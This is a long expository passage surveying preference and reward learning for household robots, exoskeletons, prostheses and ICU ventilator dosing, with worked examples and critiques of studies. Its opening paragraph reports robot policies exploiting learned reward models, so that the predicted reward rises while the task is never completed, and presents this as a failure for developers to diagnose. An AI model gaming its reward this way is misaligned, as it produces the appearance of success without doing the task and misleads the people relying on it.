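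Developers can distinguish kinds of failure by comparing the success rate predicted by the reward model with the robot's true success rate. If the predicted rate is high but the true rate is low, the policy is exploiting the reward model. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a nut-assembly task in which the predicted reward kept rising although the robot never completed the task. If both rates stay low, the rewards may be too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that general-purpose reward models mostly fail by being exploited, while its own specialised model more often fails by giving too weak a signal.

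### Practice in real homes

The strongest results from a home still rely on people to judge each attempt. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections. People label the outcome of each attempt, and an expert can take over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake.

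A single label at the end doesn't show which actions helped, so the team trained a second network to predict how much time remains until success. Suppose it predicts that folding a shirt will take another 40% of the maximum time. After another 5% has passed, it predicts 30%. The prediction has fallen by 10 points while only 5 points of time have passed, so the system marks those actions as good. If the robot drops the shirt and the prediction rises to 50%, the system marks those actions as bad. The team trains the policy on both good and bad actions with their marks attached, then runs it with the mark set to "good".

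The robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Each attempt still needs a label, but that label now provides feedback on every action in the attempt.

Other recent laundry systems also combine demonstrations with corrections. *DeMaVLA* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea, starts with about 5,000 hours of demonstrations and adds human corrections of the robot's real failures. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a folding policy that predicts its own success and uses the predictions both in training and to detect failures as they happen. The policy placed first of 62 teams in the simulated round of a 2026 competition and second in the real-world final. Larchenko ran few controlled tests, so it is unclear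 how much the predictions contributed to these results.

### Setting up a robot that scores itself

The camera has to show what determines whether the task succeeded. Liang and colleagues left out most wrist cameras when an outside view was available, and rejected one dataset's wrist views because they often didn't show the object being moved. Even a good view doesn't show how firmly a gripper is holding a glass, so a reward model may detect a weak grasp only when the glass falls.

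A model can be much less accurate when the robot or room is unfamiliar. RoboReward 8B had an average error of 0.10 points on one set of pick-and-place recordings and 1.39 on recordings of two arms handling a towel. Further training on some data from the new setting can help a lot. On a collection of robot failures and corrections, Robometer's ranking score rose from 0.44 to 0.80 after it was trained on about 11,000 examples from that collection.

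Demonstrations also need a consistent end point, because operators often keep recording after the task is done. Liang and colleagues watched ten recordings from each source and marked when the task was finished, which took about two minutes per source. Where the end points varied too much, they used the recordings only for comparisons.

Long tasks are harder to score. Robometer uses eight frames from each attempt, regardless of its length, so in a ten-minute task the frames are about 86 seconds apart and it could miss a dropped sock. In a coffee-making test, its progress score stalled when the instruction was brief but rose steadily when it listed the steps. Splitting a task into stages, as with the corn and the lid, is another solution.

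Different stages of a long task can also look alike. If an image could come from either 20% or 80% of the way through, a model that averages the two will estimate 50%, which is wrong in either case. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, give their model a memory of earlier images and have it choose the likely value closest to its previous estimate. They also recorded 3,156 episodes of robots handling parcels and medicine bottles, and labelled the frames in which something went wrong. These recordings are more realistic than reversed videos, in which a robot neatly undoes its work. However, every episode ends in success, so they can't be used to test how a model would score an attempt that never recovers.

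Time-based labels have a related fault, because they count a pause as progress. *Yuheng* (2026) replaces them with labels based on what has been achieved and gives the model reference images of key moments in the task.

Before training starts, developers can check whether it is likely to encourage attempts that only look finished. They record a few hundred attempts by the starting policy and sort them by hand into successes and different kinds of failure, such as "wrong drawer" or "held above the towel". They then compare each failure's average score with that of the attempts it could replace. If the failure scores higher, training will probably make it more common. This prediction was correct in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues tried the check. Once training begins, developers should keep labelling a random sample of attempts and count each kind of failure separately.

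## Teaching household robots one person's preferences

People disagree about which drawer the batteries belong in, even though they agree about whether a drawer is open. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people to put away the same objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. The average overlap between two people's arrangements was 0.27, calculated in the same way as for routes, so two people put roughly 40% of the objects in the same place.

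A robot can't learn where one person's mugs go by watching other people. How close its arm may pass and which belongings it must leave alone also depend on the person. The evidence has to come from one household, so there is little of it, and collecting more takes up the time of the person the robot is meant to help. It makes sense to start with the evidence that takes the least effort from that person, which is the state of the home, and then use earlier arrangements of their belongings, answers to questions and physical corrections, in that order.

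### Evidence already in the room

People have usually arranged a home to suit themselves before any robot arrives. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, score a candidate reward r by how likely it makes the state that the robot finds:

P(state | r) = Σ P(ξ | r)

The sum runs over every past trajectory ξ that would have ended in this state. The probability of each trajectory comes from applying the Boltzmann rule to one action at a time.

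Suppose someone who doesn't care about a vase in the middle of a room has a 10% chance of knocking it over each time they walk through, and someone who cares never knocks it over. The chance that the vase is still intact after 20 walks is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, if the person doesn't care and 100% if they do, so an intact vase is about 8 times as likely if the person cares. After two walks, it is only 1.2 times as likely. If the vase stands in a corner that nobody passes, its condition is no evidence of whether the person cares.

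Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in small grid worlds. A robot told only to reach a door avoided a vase on the way. It broke a vase far from the person's route, unless it didn't know where the person had started and so had to consider more routes. The method can also recognise changes that people want. In one grid, a battery was missing and a toy train was running, so the robot inferred that it should keep the train supplied with batteries. Methods that penalise every change let the train stop.

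The robot needs to know how its world works, which features might matter and how long the person has been acting. It learns little if it assumes too short a time, while assuming too long still tends to teach it what to avoid but can make it miss what to do. For example, if the person has picked two apples and the robot wrongly assumes they had 100 steps to do it, they will seem uninterested in apples.

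These tests used a program in place of a person, and there was no user study. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the sum over all possible pasts with learned models that work backwards from one state. The method reproduced skills in a physics simulator, which is still very different from a home. Real rooms also contain things people left out of place in a hurry, such as a mug on the sofa. For now, the state of a home is better evidence of what a robot shouldn't disturb than of what it should do.

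### Copying earlier arrangements

A robot can learn more from a few shelves that a person has already arranged. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) introduces PARSEC, a benchmark built from the choices of 72 online workers. Each worker arranged six sets of objects in one on-screen space, such as a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. The benchmark removes objects from one arrangement, and a program has to put them back based on the other five arrangements and the objects still on the shelves. Removing different objects turned 432 arrangements into 110,000 examples, but these reflect the preferences of only 72 people.

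Ramachandruni and Chernova's method, ContextSortLM, uses the language model GPT-4 to write rules for each earlier arrangement. The method merges these rules into one list, which can allow several places for the same kind of object, and then places the new objects. It assumes that the person's habits are stable and that the objects already on the shelves are where the person wants them.

Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, train a much smaller model, PEM, for each person and room. PEM scores every surface for an object, partly by what is already on it, and the Boltzmann formula turns the scores into probabilities. They train PEM by hiding objects from the earlier arrangements and having it predict where they were. Their full system, APOLLO, uses PEM's answer unless the top two probabilities are close, when it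 queries a language model.

| Method | Evidence it uses | Objects placed where the person put them |
|---|---|---|
| APOLLO | Earlier arrangements and current shelves | 61% |
| PEM alone | Earlier arrangements and current shelves | 59% |
| ContextSortLM | Earlier arrangements and current shelves | 59% |
| APRICOT, without its usual questions to the user | Earlier arrangements and current shelves | 53% |
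| TidyBot | One earlier arrangement | 44% |
| ConSOR | Current shelves | 31% |

PEM matched the GPT-4 method with only five arrangements, and it runs on an ordinary processor, so the records of someone's shelves could stay in their home. A current language model might do better than GPT-4. APOLLO's two-point lead is small, and some of it may come from tuning, because Collin and Ayub chose the cut-off for "close" by trying different values on saved predictions.

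APOLLO abstains when it decides that an object doesn't belong in the room, and leaves that object unplaced. Despite the paper's title, it doesn't abstain because it is unsure. PARSEC doesn't test abstention, so Collin and Ayub had a language model invent 30 users with habits such as keeping everything low enough to reach.

| Method | Correct place, for objects that belong | Left alone, for objects that don't |
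|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 30% | 22% |
| PEM alone | 17% | 56% |
| APOLLO | 25% | 47% |

Placing objects and leaving them alone are different skills, and these figures show that a method can be good at one and poor at the other. The figures don't show how well a method would do either for real people. Even the number of objects to leave alone was partly the researchers' choice, because they randomly deleted 60% of those that the language model had left unplaced.

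Fashae and colleagues wanted a reward that could also explain a placement. Theirs is a weighted sum of four scores:

- whether objects fit naturally into the space
- whether the ones used most are easy to reach
- whether things used together are near each other
- whether everything is where most people would expect it

A 12-item questionnaire supplies each person's weights, and a planner searches for the arrangement with the highest total. For four participants, the planner matched 90% and 80% of placements in kitchens and 60% and 40% in living rooms. The lowest figure was for someone who weighted all four reasons equally, which gave the planner little basis for choosing one arrangement over another. The researchers picked these four for their contrasting weights, so the results are weak evidence of how well the planner would work for the other 59.

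### Choosing what to ask

The language model that APOLLO consults has no information about the owner beyond the same arrangements. Asking the owner a question would add information, but answering takes effort. In *active preference learning*, a program therefore chooses the comparisons that should be most informative. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that picks the pair of trajectories for which the person's answer should rule out the largest volume of possible reward weights.

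In the coffee example, the straight path takes 6 seconds, 2 of them above the laptop, and the detour takes 9. Each second of carrying subtracts 1 point, and each second above the laptop subtracts a further 0, 1, 2 or 3 points, which the robot initially considers equally likely. With β = 1, the owner would choose the detour with probability 5%, 27%, 73% or 95%, respectively. If the owner chooses it, the robot multiplies the probability of each penalty by the matching figure and rescales the results to sum to 1. The probability that the penalty is 2 or 3 rises from 50% to 84%.

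The volume removed is the amount by which the probabilities shrink before rescaling, here one half. But a choice between two identical paths would score just as well. The owner would pick each path half the time regardless of the penalty, so all the probabilities would halve, and rescaling would restore their original values. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for active learning, notes that volume removal often produces questions about very similar trajectories.

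Another rule, information gain, starts with the robot's uncertainty about the owner's answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew the reward. It gives 0.44 bits for the straight path against the detour and 0 for two identical paths. One bit is the information needed to settle an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The rule therefore favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the owner can easily give. In simulations for *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, robots learned faster with this rule than with volume removal and got fewer wrong answers early on.

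Sadigh and colleagues tested their method in simulated driving, where it learned faster than methods that didn't choose their questions, and then ran a study with people. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) adds that a program should use any demonstrations before choosing comparisons. For the same reason, a household robot should look at the shelves before asking about them.

Some preferences are easier to state than to show. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that watches through the user's smart glasses and asks about objects as the user handles them, for example what the user usually drinks from a cup. A language model lists facts that could change how the robot helps later, such as who owns the cup and who else may use it, and removes any it already has. It scores each remaining fact from 0 to 2 for both relevance to the current activity and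 usefulness, then asks about the fact with the highest product of the two scores.

In a mock home, 18 people each tidied three sets of five objects, teaching the robot in a different way for each set. They rated each burden from 1 to 7, with 7 the worst.

| Measure | User volunteers facts | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the robot still needs | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
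| Having to recall the situation | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| People who liked it best | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Overall workload hardly differed, so questions seem to change the kind of effort more than the amount. There is only weak evidence that questions during tidying interrupt people more. One participant complained that the robot said it had remembered an answer but didn't say what the answer was. A designer could fix this by having the robot repeat the fact. The study measured what teaching was like for the user and didn't test whether the robot gave better help afterwards.

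### Learning from a push

A person who sees a robot arm heading over a laptop may push the arm away. Most robots that work near people give way to a push and then return to their plan. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the push as evidence about the reward, using a method that Bajcsy's team first published in 2017.

The robot bends its planned path smoothly through the point to which the person pushed it. It assumes that the person pushed on purpose and that the bent path is better than the planned one. It also assumes that small changes are likelier than large ones, because pushing takes effort. After some approximation, the most probable weights are

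new weight = old weight + α · (feature on the bent path − feature on the planned path)

The number α sets how far one push can move a weight. In this example, α is 2, and the coffee robot starts with weights of zero for the laptop and for carrying the mug high. The penalty for time stays fixed at 1 point per second. The owner pushes the arm sideways and accidentally lifts it a little.

| Feature | Planned path | Bent path | New weight if both change | New weight if only one changes |
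|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds above the laptop | 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Seconds held high | 0 | 0.4 | +0.8 | 0 |

The straight path now scores −6 − 2 × 2 = −10 and the detour −9, so one push is enough to change the route. But if both weights change, the robot also gains 0.8 points for each second it holds the mug high. Holding it high for the whole detour scores −9 + 0.8 × 9 = −1.8, so the robot will do that, and the owner will have to correct it again. Losey and colleagues therefore also tried changing only the weight of the feature that changed most.

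Two user studies used a real robot arm carrying a cup. In the first, ten people used less force and spent less time correcting the arm when it learned from their pushes than when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 when it learned and 1.7 when it didn't, but they didn't find it more predictable.

In the second study, 12 people tried both versions of the update. Changing one weight at a time led to fewer updates in the wrong direction. It produced better final weights when the robot had two things wrong, but the results were mixed when only one thing was wrong. The two versions took about the same time and force. All but one of the participants in the two studies had technical backgrounds.

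### When the real reason is not on the list

Changing one weight at a time helps only if the right feature is among those the robot can measure. If "seconds close to the owner" replaces "seconds above the laptop" on the robot's list, the same push still moves the mug away from the laptop but, because of where the owner is sitting, also adds 0.6 seconds close to the owner. This is the largest change the robot can measure, so it raises that weight to +1.2. The robot loses only 1 point for each second that passes, so it gains a net 0.2 points for every second it lingers beside its owner. It still has no reason to avoid the laptop, and further pushes of the same kind will raise the wrong weight further.

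This failure is typical in homes because designers have to write the list before they know what each household cares about. In Fashae and colleagues' study, 21% to 32% of written explanations raised something outside the four reasons. Many of these were refinements, such as a missing hook, but others raised new concerns, namely looks and the wishes of other people. Ramachandruni and Chernova's raters objected to irrelevant objects in the vegetable drawer or on an easy-to-reach shelf. They blamed the robot, but the information was missing from its description of the furniture. A list can also be too coarse to tell people apart. When researchers learned driving preferences from comparisons using hand-designed features, they got similar rewards for different participants.

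One remedy, developed by Andreea Bobu and colleagues, is to check whether any weights on the known features would make a push sensible. If none would, the robot treats the push as a sign that a feature is missing and learns little from it. This prevents the lingering but doesn't protect the laptop. In later work, Bobu's group let people teach the missing feature by guiding the arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to one where it is weak. A neural network learns the feature from several of these movements, and the robot can then give it a weight.

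People can also say why they prefer one option. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) adds questions about features to ordinary comparisons. In simulation, this made learning the true reward much faster, especially when the simulated people were fully aware of their own reward. The questions cover only features the designer has listed, but people speaking freely, as drivers did while correcting a simulated car, can mention new ones. The robot then has to connect their words to something it can measure.

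### Checking the result with the person who lives there

Comparing predicted placements with the person's own takes little effort and is repeatable, but it treats every difference as an error. Someone who keeps mugs on either of two shelves may be happy with both. Ramachandruni and Chernova therefore also count how many objects a program has grouped wrongly, ignoring which shelf each group is on. Knowing how often people repeat their own placements would also help.

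Ratings can disagree with accuracy. Ramachandruni and Chernova had 108 outsiders study a person's earlier arrangements and judge whether each program's result matched that person's preferences perfectly. APRICOT was less accurate than ContextSortLM in every type of storage, yet in two of the three types, slightly more raters called its results a perfect match. With only 36 examples, this could be due to chance. The raters were also guessing at a stranger's preferences, which some said were unclear. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* tested personal rewards more directly. It showed the people who had answered the questions two final trajectories, each based on a different way of choosing questions.

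The number of corrections over time is the measure closest to what an owner would notice. In one of Losey and colleagues' simulations, a clumsy user had to correct the robot during an average of 5.2 time steps when it changed all its weights at once, and 3.6 when it changed one at a time. In a real home, a falling count could also mean that the person has given up correcting the robot, so developers should also ask owners how satisfied they are.

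Much of the evidence in this field rests on invented users or assigned preferences.

| Work | Whose preferences the robot learned |
|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, Lindner and colleagues | Simulated agents |
| PARSEC, including APOLLO's results on it | 72 real people, arranging objects on a screen |
| APOLLO's tests of leaving objects alone | 30 users invented by a language model |
| Fashae and colleagues | Real people, arranging objects on a screen |
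| Losey and colleagues' user studies | Preferences set by the researchers and taught by real people |
| Hu and colleagues | 18 real people, imagining that the objects were theirs |

Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, also wrote the preferences themselves, and participants scored pictures of the results against those preferences. At home, people may not know exactly what they want until they see the robot do something else, and assigning preferences removes this difficulty from the study.

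### Homes that people share

All the update rules above assume one person with one reward. If one resident pushes the arm higher and another pushes it lower, the changes cancel out and both keep correcting it. If the number of corrections never falls, it is worth checking whether the robot is learning from people who disagree. Earlier arrangements have the same problem, since they may reflect a compromise or just the habits of whoever tidies most.

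In a home with several residents, recording who supplied each piece of evidence solves part of the problem. Hu and colleagues' system stores whom each fact concerns, so one person's coffee cup doesn't become everyone's, but this doesn't determine where shared mugs should go. Adding up the residents' learned rewards can be unfair because the robot can't separate β from the size of the reward. A resident who answers more consistently will seem to care more, and so will one who pushes harder. Collin and Ayub leave homes with several users to future work.

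Until there is a better method, residents should decide together about shared things, and the robot should follow that decision instead of inferring one. Rules about what the robot must not touch are easier to combine, because each person can put their own belongings off limits and the robot can obey every rule without working out who cares most.

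## Tuning exoskeletons and prostheses to the wearer

An exoskeleton is a powered frame that applies torque, or turning force, at joints such as the hip or ankle. A powered prosthesis does this in place of a missing limb. Each device has one wearer at a time, so a program that tunes it doesn't have to reconcile several people's preferences, as a household robot may have to. The wearer can feel whether the device helps but can't demonstrate what it should do, because nobody can act out the torque a motor should apply at each moment of a stride.

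The reward function only has to cover a few control settings, such as the size and timing of the largest push. But it has to be learned from very few trials, because each one means more walking and tired people give less reliable answers. A typical procedure has six steps.

1. An engineer picks two to four settings to tune, sets safe limits for them and fixes the rest.
2. The wearer gets used to the device, then walks with one combination of settings and with another.
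3. The wearer says which was better, or that there was no difference.
4. A program updates its estimate of how much the wearer likes every combination, including those not yet tried.
5. The program picks the next pair, and the wearer repeats steps 2 to 4.
6. At the end, the wearer compares the chosen settings with others without knowing which is which.

Participants in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) walked for 10 minutes to get used to the device and then made 12 comparisons. After a rest, they did another round to check the result.

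### A preference curve from a few answers

Most of these programs model the reward with a Gaussian process, which allows a curve of almost any shape but assumes that similar settings have similar rewards. Before any answers arrive, the reward of each setting follows a normal distribution, and the rewards of neighbouring settings are strongly correlated. A weighted sum of features doesn't suit this problem because the best torque is often in the middle of the range, and a sum that includes torque as a feature always favours one end.

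The choice model is

P(A over B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / s)

Here f is the reward, s is the amount of noise in the wearer's judgement, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The formula behaves much like the Bradley–Terry one.

Suppose an ankle exoskeleton can apply a peak torque of 8, 14 or 20 newton-metres. The reward for each torque starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is 0.6 between rewards for neighbouring torques and 0.1 between those for 8 and 20, and s is 0.2. The wearer prefers 14 over 8, then 14 over 20.

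| Most probable reward | 8 | 14 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first answer | −0.18 | +0.18 | +0.22 |
| After both answers | +0.05 | +0.39 | +0.05 |

The program makes its first update by finding the most probable curve. A wider gap between 14 and 8 would make the wearer's answer more likely, but the starting assumptions make wide gaps less plausible. The two effects balance at a gap of 0.35, where the wearer would give this answer 96% of the time. The estimate for 20 also rises, although the wearer hasn't tried it, because the reward at 20 is more closely correlated with the reward at 14 than with the reward at 8. The most promising setting is now 20, so the program tries it next.

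In the second update, the program fits both answers together. The estimate for 20 falls, and the estimate for 8 rises because 8 is close to the winner and far from the loser. The curve now peaks in the middle, but the gap of 0.34 between 14 and either alternative has a standard deviation of about 0.42, so the program needs more answers before anyone should rely on this result.

Wearers often can't tell two settings apart. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) adds a tie as a possible response in the choice model. With the paper's parameter values, two equally good settings produce a tie 55% of the time.

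Unlike the active questions for robot arms, when the program chooses the next pair here, it tries to find the best setting rather than learn the whole curve, so the wearer walks much less with bad settings. One common rule scores each setting by its estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty and reduces the bonus as answers accumulate.

### Early studies

*Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) used this kind of model with Atalante, an exoskeleton that moves the wearer's legs. Three able-bodied people each tried 20 gaits with different step lengths. They compared each gait with the one before, because people had difficulty remembering more than two. They could also ask for longer or shorter steps.

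Each participant then walked with the gaits at the highest, average and lowest points of their estimated curve, in random order, and ranked them blind. All three participants' rankings matched their curves. The chance of this happening with random rankings is 1 in 216, although telling the best gait from the worst is a fairly easy test.

More settings make the search much harder. With ten values per setting, two settings have 100 combinations and six have a million. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) deals with this by searching along one line through the space of settings at a time.

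People can also do the search themselves. In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons* (Ingraham, Remy and Rouse, 2022), participants tuned an ankle exoskeleton by touching a blank grid on a tablet. One direction changed the torque and the other its timing, but nobody told them this. According to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022), people new to exoskeletons took about 1 minute 45 seconds on average to settle on a preference. Experienced users wanted much more assistance than these newcomers, who wanted more as they gained experience.

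### Two walking studies from 2026

In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let people do the tuning themselves, adjusting four timings of a hip exoskeleton. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used comparisons and a Gaussian process to tune six settings of another hip exoskeleton.

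| | Schäfer and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11, new to exoskeletons | 5, familiar with the device |
| Trials | Median of 30.5 settings | 20 comparisons per run |
| Average time | 10.9 minutes | 20.6 minutes, including the final check |
| Energy use compared with the device switched off | 16.6% lower | 14.5% to 15.4% lower |
| Energy use compared with no device | 13.1% lower (estimated) | 8.6% to 13.0% lower |

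The last row matters more to a potential user, because a switched-off exoskeleton only adds weight. Liu and colleagues' device weighs 3.8 kilograms, and they tested its physical effects on only two or three participants.

After the 20 comparisons, Liu and colleagues ran a final check without telling participants that it had begun. The paper gives the length of each check as two comparisons in one place and five in another. Participants chose the tuned settings over random ones 90.7% of the time, but most random settings are easy to beat, and participants chose the tuned settings less often when the random ones were similar to them. Comparing the tuned settings with the starting settings, or with good average settings, would have been a harder test.

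In Schäfer and colleagues' study, people changed one timing at a time in 97.5% of cases, and some explored in only one direction from the starting value. A program that picks the pairs of settings to compare can avoid both habits. The researchers didn't run a blind preference test or ask anyone to tune the device twice, so their study doesn't show how repeatable the choices were.

### Preference against energy cost

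The usual measured goal for walking devices is to reduce the wearer's energy use. Researchers estimate this from breathing, which responds slowly, so testing each setting takes minutes. Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) developed a faster method in *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*. They trained a model on data from about 3,600 walking conditions to predict which of two settings uses less energy from sensor measurements of ankle movement, so the wearer doesn't have to compare them.

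This took 32 minutes in the laboratory, a quarter of the time needed with breathing measurements. After an hour of tuning outdoors, participants walked 9% faster and used 17% less energy to cover a given distance than in normal shoes. Liu and colleagues' preference-tuned device saved 4.5% outdoors compared with no device, but it assisted a different joint with much less torque, so the figures don't show which goal works better.

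The two goals agreed reasonably well in Schäfer and colleagues' study, perhaps partly because the researchers had asked participants to find a preferred setting that reduced effort. Moving any one timing by up to 8% of a stride made no significant difference to energy use. If energy use is this flat around the preferred settings, wearers can choose among nearby settings for comfort with little effect on energy use. But breathing measurements are noisy, and with 11 people the study could have missed small differences.

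Preference and energy use can also diverge. Participants in *A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control* tried two ways of controlling a hip exoskeleton, and some preferred the one that made them use more energy. Some liked that one controller made every step feel nearly the same. Tucker and colleagues could not infer preference from energy use with Atalante, because the exoskeleton does the walking. Reducing energy use is a sensible goal for someone who tires quickly, but it leaves out comfort and stability, and people won't wear a device they find unpleasant.

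### A tuning run that failed

*Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* (Welker, Voloshina and colleagues, 2021) tried both goals with five people who had lost a leg below the knee, some of whom took part in more than one experiment. Tuning for energy use reduced it by at most 3.5% compared with generic settings, barely above the measurement error of 2% to 3%.

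One participant then did a run based on comfort. He walked for 23 seconds with each combination of four settings and said whether it was better or worse than the one before. An optimisation algorithm used his answers to choose new combinations. At the end, he could ask for any of three controllers in any order before ranking them.

| Controller | Stiffness (N·m/rad) | Time of peak torque (% of stance) | Rank | His comment |
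|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | 800 | 65% | 1 | "just right" |
| Generic settings | 900 | 80% | 2 | "too springy" |
| Optimised settings | 1,041 | 69% | 3 | "too passive" |

The wearer judged that the run had made the prosthesis worse. Without his final ranking, the researchers would have had "optimised" settings and no sign that anything was wrong. The ranking had to include the starting settings, because a comparison with random settings alone could have made the run look successful. This was one ranking by one person, and the paper doesn't say it was blind. A random ranking would put the optimised settings last one time in three, so the result is weak evidence that the method fails in general, but it is a good reason not to use those settings.

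Welker and colleagues can't say why the run failed. People with amputations can't feel the prosthetic ankle directly, and they may need longer to adapt. Another of their tests suggests that short trials can mislead. The same man and another participant had chosen a controller's settings by telling the researchers what they liked as they walked. When they later tried it without knowing which controller it was, the first man found it comfortable at the start but said it "didn't feel good later", and the other said it had "definitely not enough push-off". Walking with these settings also took more energy than walking with any other controller tested with these two people, 14% and 6% more than with the generic one.

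### What this kind of tuning requires

The wearer's answers have to be repeatable, which developers can check by repeating a few pairs of settings later in the session, in the opposite order. If errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, someone who gives the same answer 80% of the time picks the better setting about 89% of the time. Participants in Baek and colleagues' study rated each setting and compared it with the last one. If the two answers conflicted, participants gave both again until the answers agreed. This removes slips, but the study used only the final answers, which make people look more consistent than they were, so developers should keep the first answers too.

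Wearers also need time to adapt. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study in which people's energy use kept falling with training until they had walked for about 109 minutes, spread over several days. A standard Gaussian process gives a beginner's first answer as much weight as one from weeks later, so its estimate can fall between what the person used to like and what they like now. Baek and colleagues suggest giving older answers less weight. Developers can also schedule a new tuning session after a few weeks of use.

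Preferences also change with walking speed. Baek and colleagues had six people try 101 ankle settings at each of three speeds, and at higher speeds they tended to prefer more torque, applied earlier. Using answers from one speed to help estimate preferences at the others helped when data were scarce. Five trials per speed with this sharing reproduced the preference curves fitted to the full data about as well as eight trials per speed without it. In simulations, however, sharing made the estimates worse when preferences at different speeds had little in common.

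Every setting needs safe limits before the first trial, because the program will test combinations that nobody has walked with. Schäfer and colleagues fixed the peak torque at 12 newton-metres, about 17% of what the hip itself produces in walking, and kept neighbouring timings at least 10% of a stride apart. Most of these studies involved healthy adults, and limits that are safe for them may not be safe for someone recovering from a stroke. If the preferred setting is at a limit, the best one may lie beyond it, but an engineer or clinician should decide whether to extend the range.

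The last requirement is a blind retest that compares the tuned settings with the starting settings and a good generic alternative, in random order and with several repeats. A wearer with no preference would choose the tuned settings in two out of two comparisons one time in 4, but in five out of five only one time in 32. Each retest should last several minutes, since a setting that feels good for 20 seconds may not feel good for a whole walk.

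## Learning treatment goals from medical records

A program can learn exoskeleton settings by trying them on a wearer, who can soon say whether a new one feels better, but doctors can't let it learn drug doses this way because its early mistakes would harm patients. Researchers therefore start with hospital records of what doctors did and how their patients fared, and they also have to use past records to evaluate what the program learns.

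Studies that learn treatment goals from medical records have two aims. One is to explain what clinicians did by describing the goals they seem to be pursuing, for example how much extra time on a ventilator they will accept to avoid a relapse. The other is to recommend treatment that would leave patients better off than their own doctors' choices would, but the records contain no outcomes for treatments that nobody gave.

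### From ventilator records to seven weights

*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) used IRL to describe how doctors take intensive-care patients off ventilators. Waiting too long can harm the patient, but a patient who comes off too early may have to go back on. Doctors also have to choose a sedative dose while the patient is on the ventilator.

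1. **Patients.** The researchers began with 8,860 adult admissions in MIMIC-III, a research database from a Boston hospital. They dropped patients who spent less than 24 hours on a ventilator or didn't leave hospital alive. They used 707 admissions in which the sedative was propofol, 566 for training and 141 for testing.
2. **States.** Each state has 13 features, including heart rate, oxygen saturation, age and whether the patient is on the ventilator. Staff take measurements at irregular times, so a program estimated values for every ten minutes.
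3. **Actions.** The ventilator can be on or off and the propofol at one of four levels, which makes eight combinations.
4. **Reward.** Following earlier work with clinicians in Pennsylvania, the researchers wrote seven terms and left only their weights to be learned.
5. **Fitting.** They first tried to match the average features of the doctors' behaviour, but training never settled, which they blamed on features that depend on the length of stay. They then used Bayesian IRL. The program tries a set of weights, estimates the best policy for them, and uses the Boltzmann rule to compute how probable the doctors' actions would be. It then moves step by step towards weights that make those actions more probable.

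With equal weights, each term would get 0.14. The program learned these instead:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Vital signs in a normal range | 0.26 |
| Sudden changes in vital signs | 0.06 |
| Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Staying off it | 0.12 |
| Being off it when oxygen or pressure readings are outside guideline limits | 0.08 |
| Staying on it | 0.28 |
| Going back on it | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors care most about keeping vital signs stable and avoiding extra hours on the ventilator. But their printed formula adds the term for staying on the ventilator instead of subtracting it. If the program also added it, the largest weight would mean that doctors want to keep patients on the machine.

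The test doesn't support the learned weights either. On the test patients, the learned policy chose the same combination of actions as the doctors 53.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for equal weights and 14% to 24% for random weights. The test can therefore rule out some rewards, but it can't show whether the learned weights or the equal weights, which are quite different, better describe the doctors' goals.

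The policy matched 99.7% of doctors' ventilator decisions and 54.2% of their sedative doses. The ventilator figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the policy's inputs include whether the ventilator is already on. A day has 144 ten-minute steps, and a rule that always left the ventilator as it was would be wrong only at the few steps when doctors changed it.

### What the records leave out

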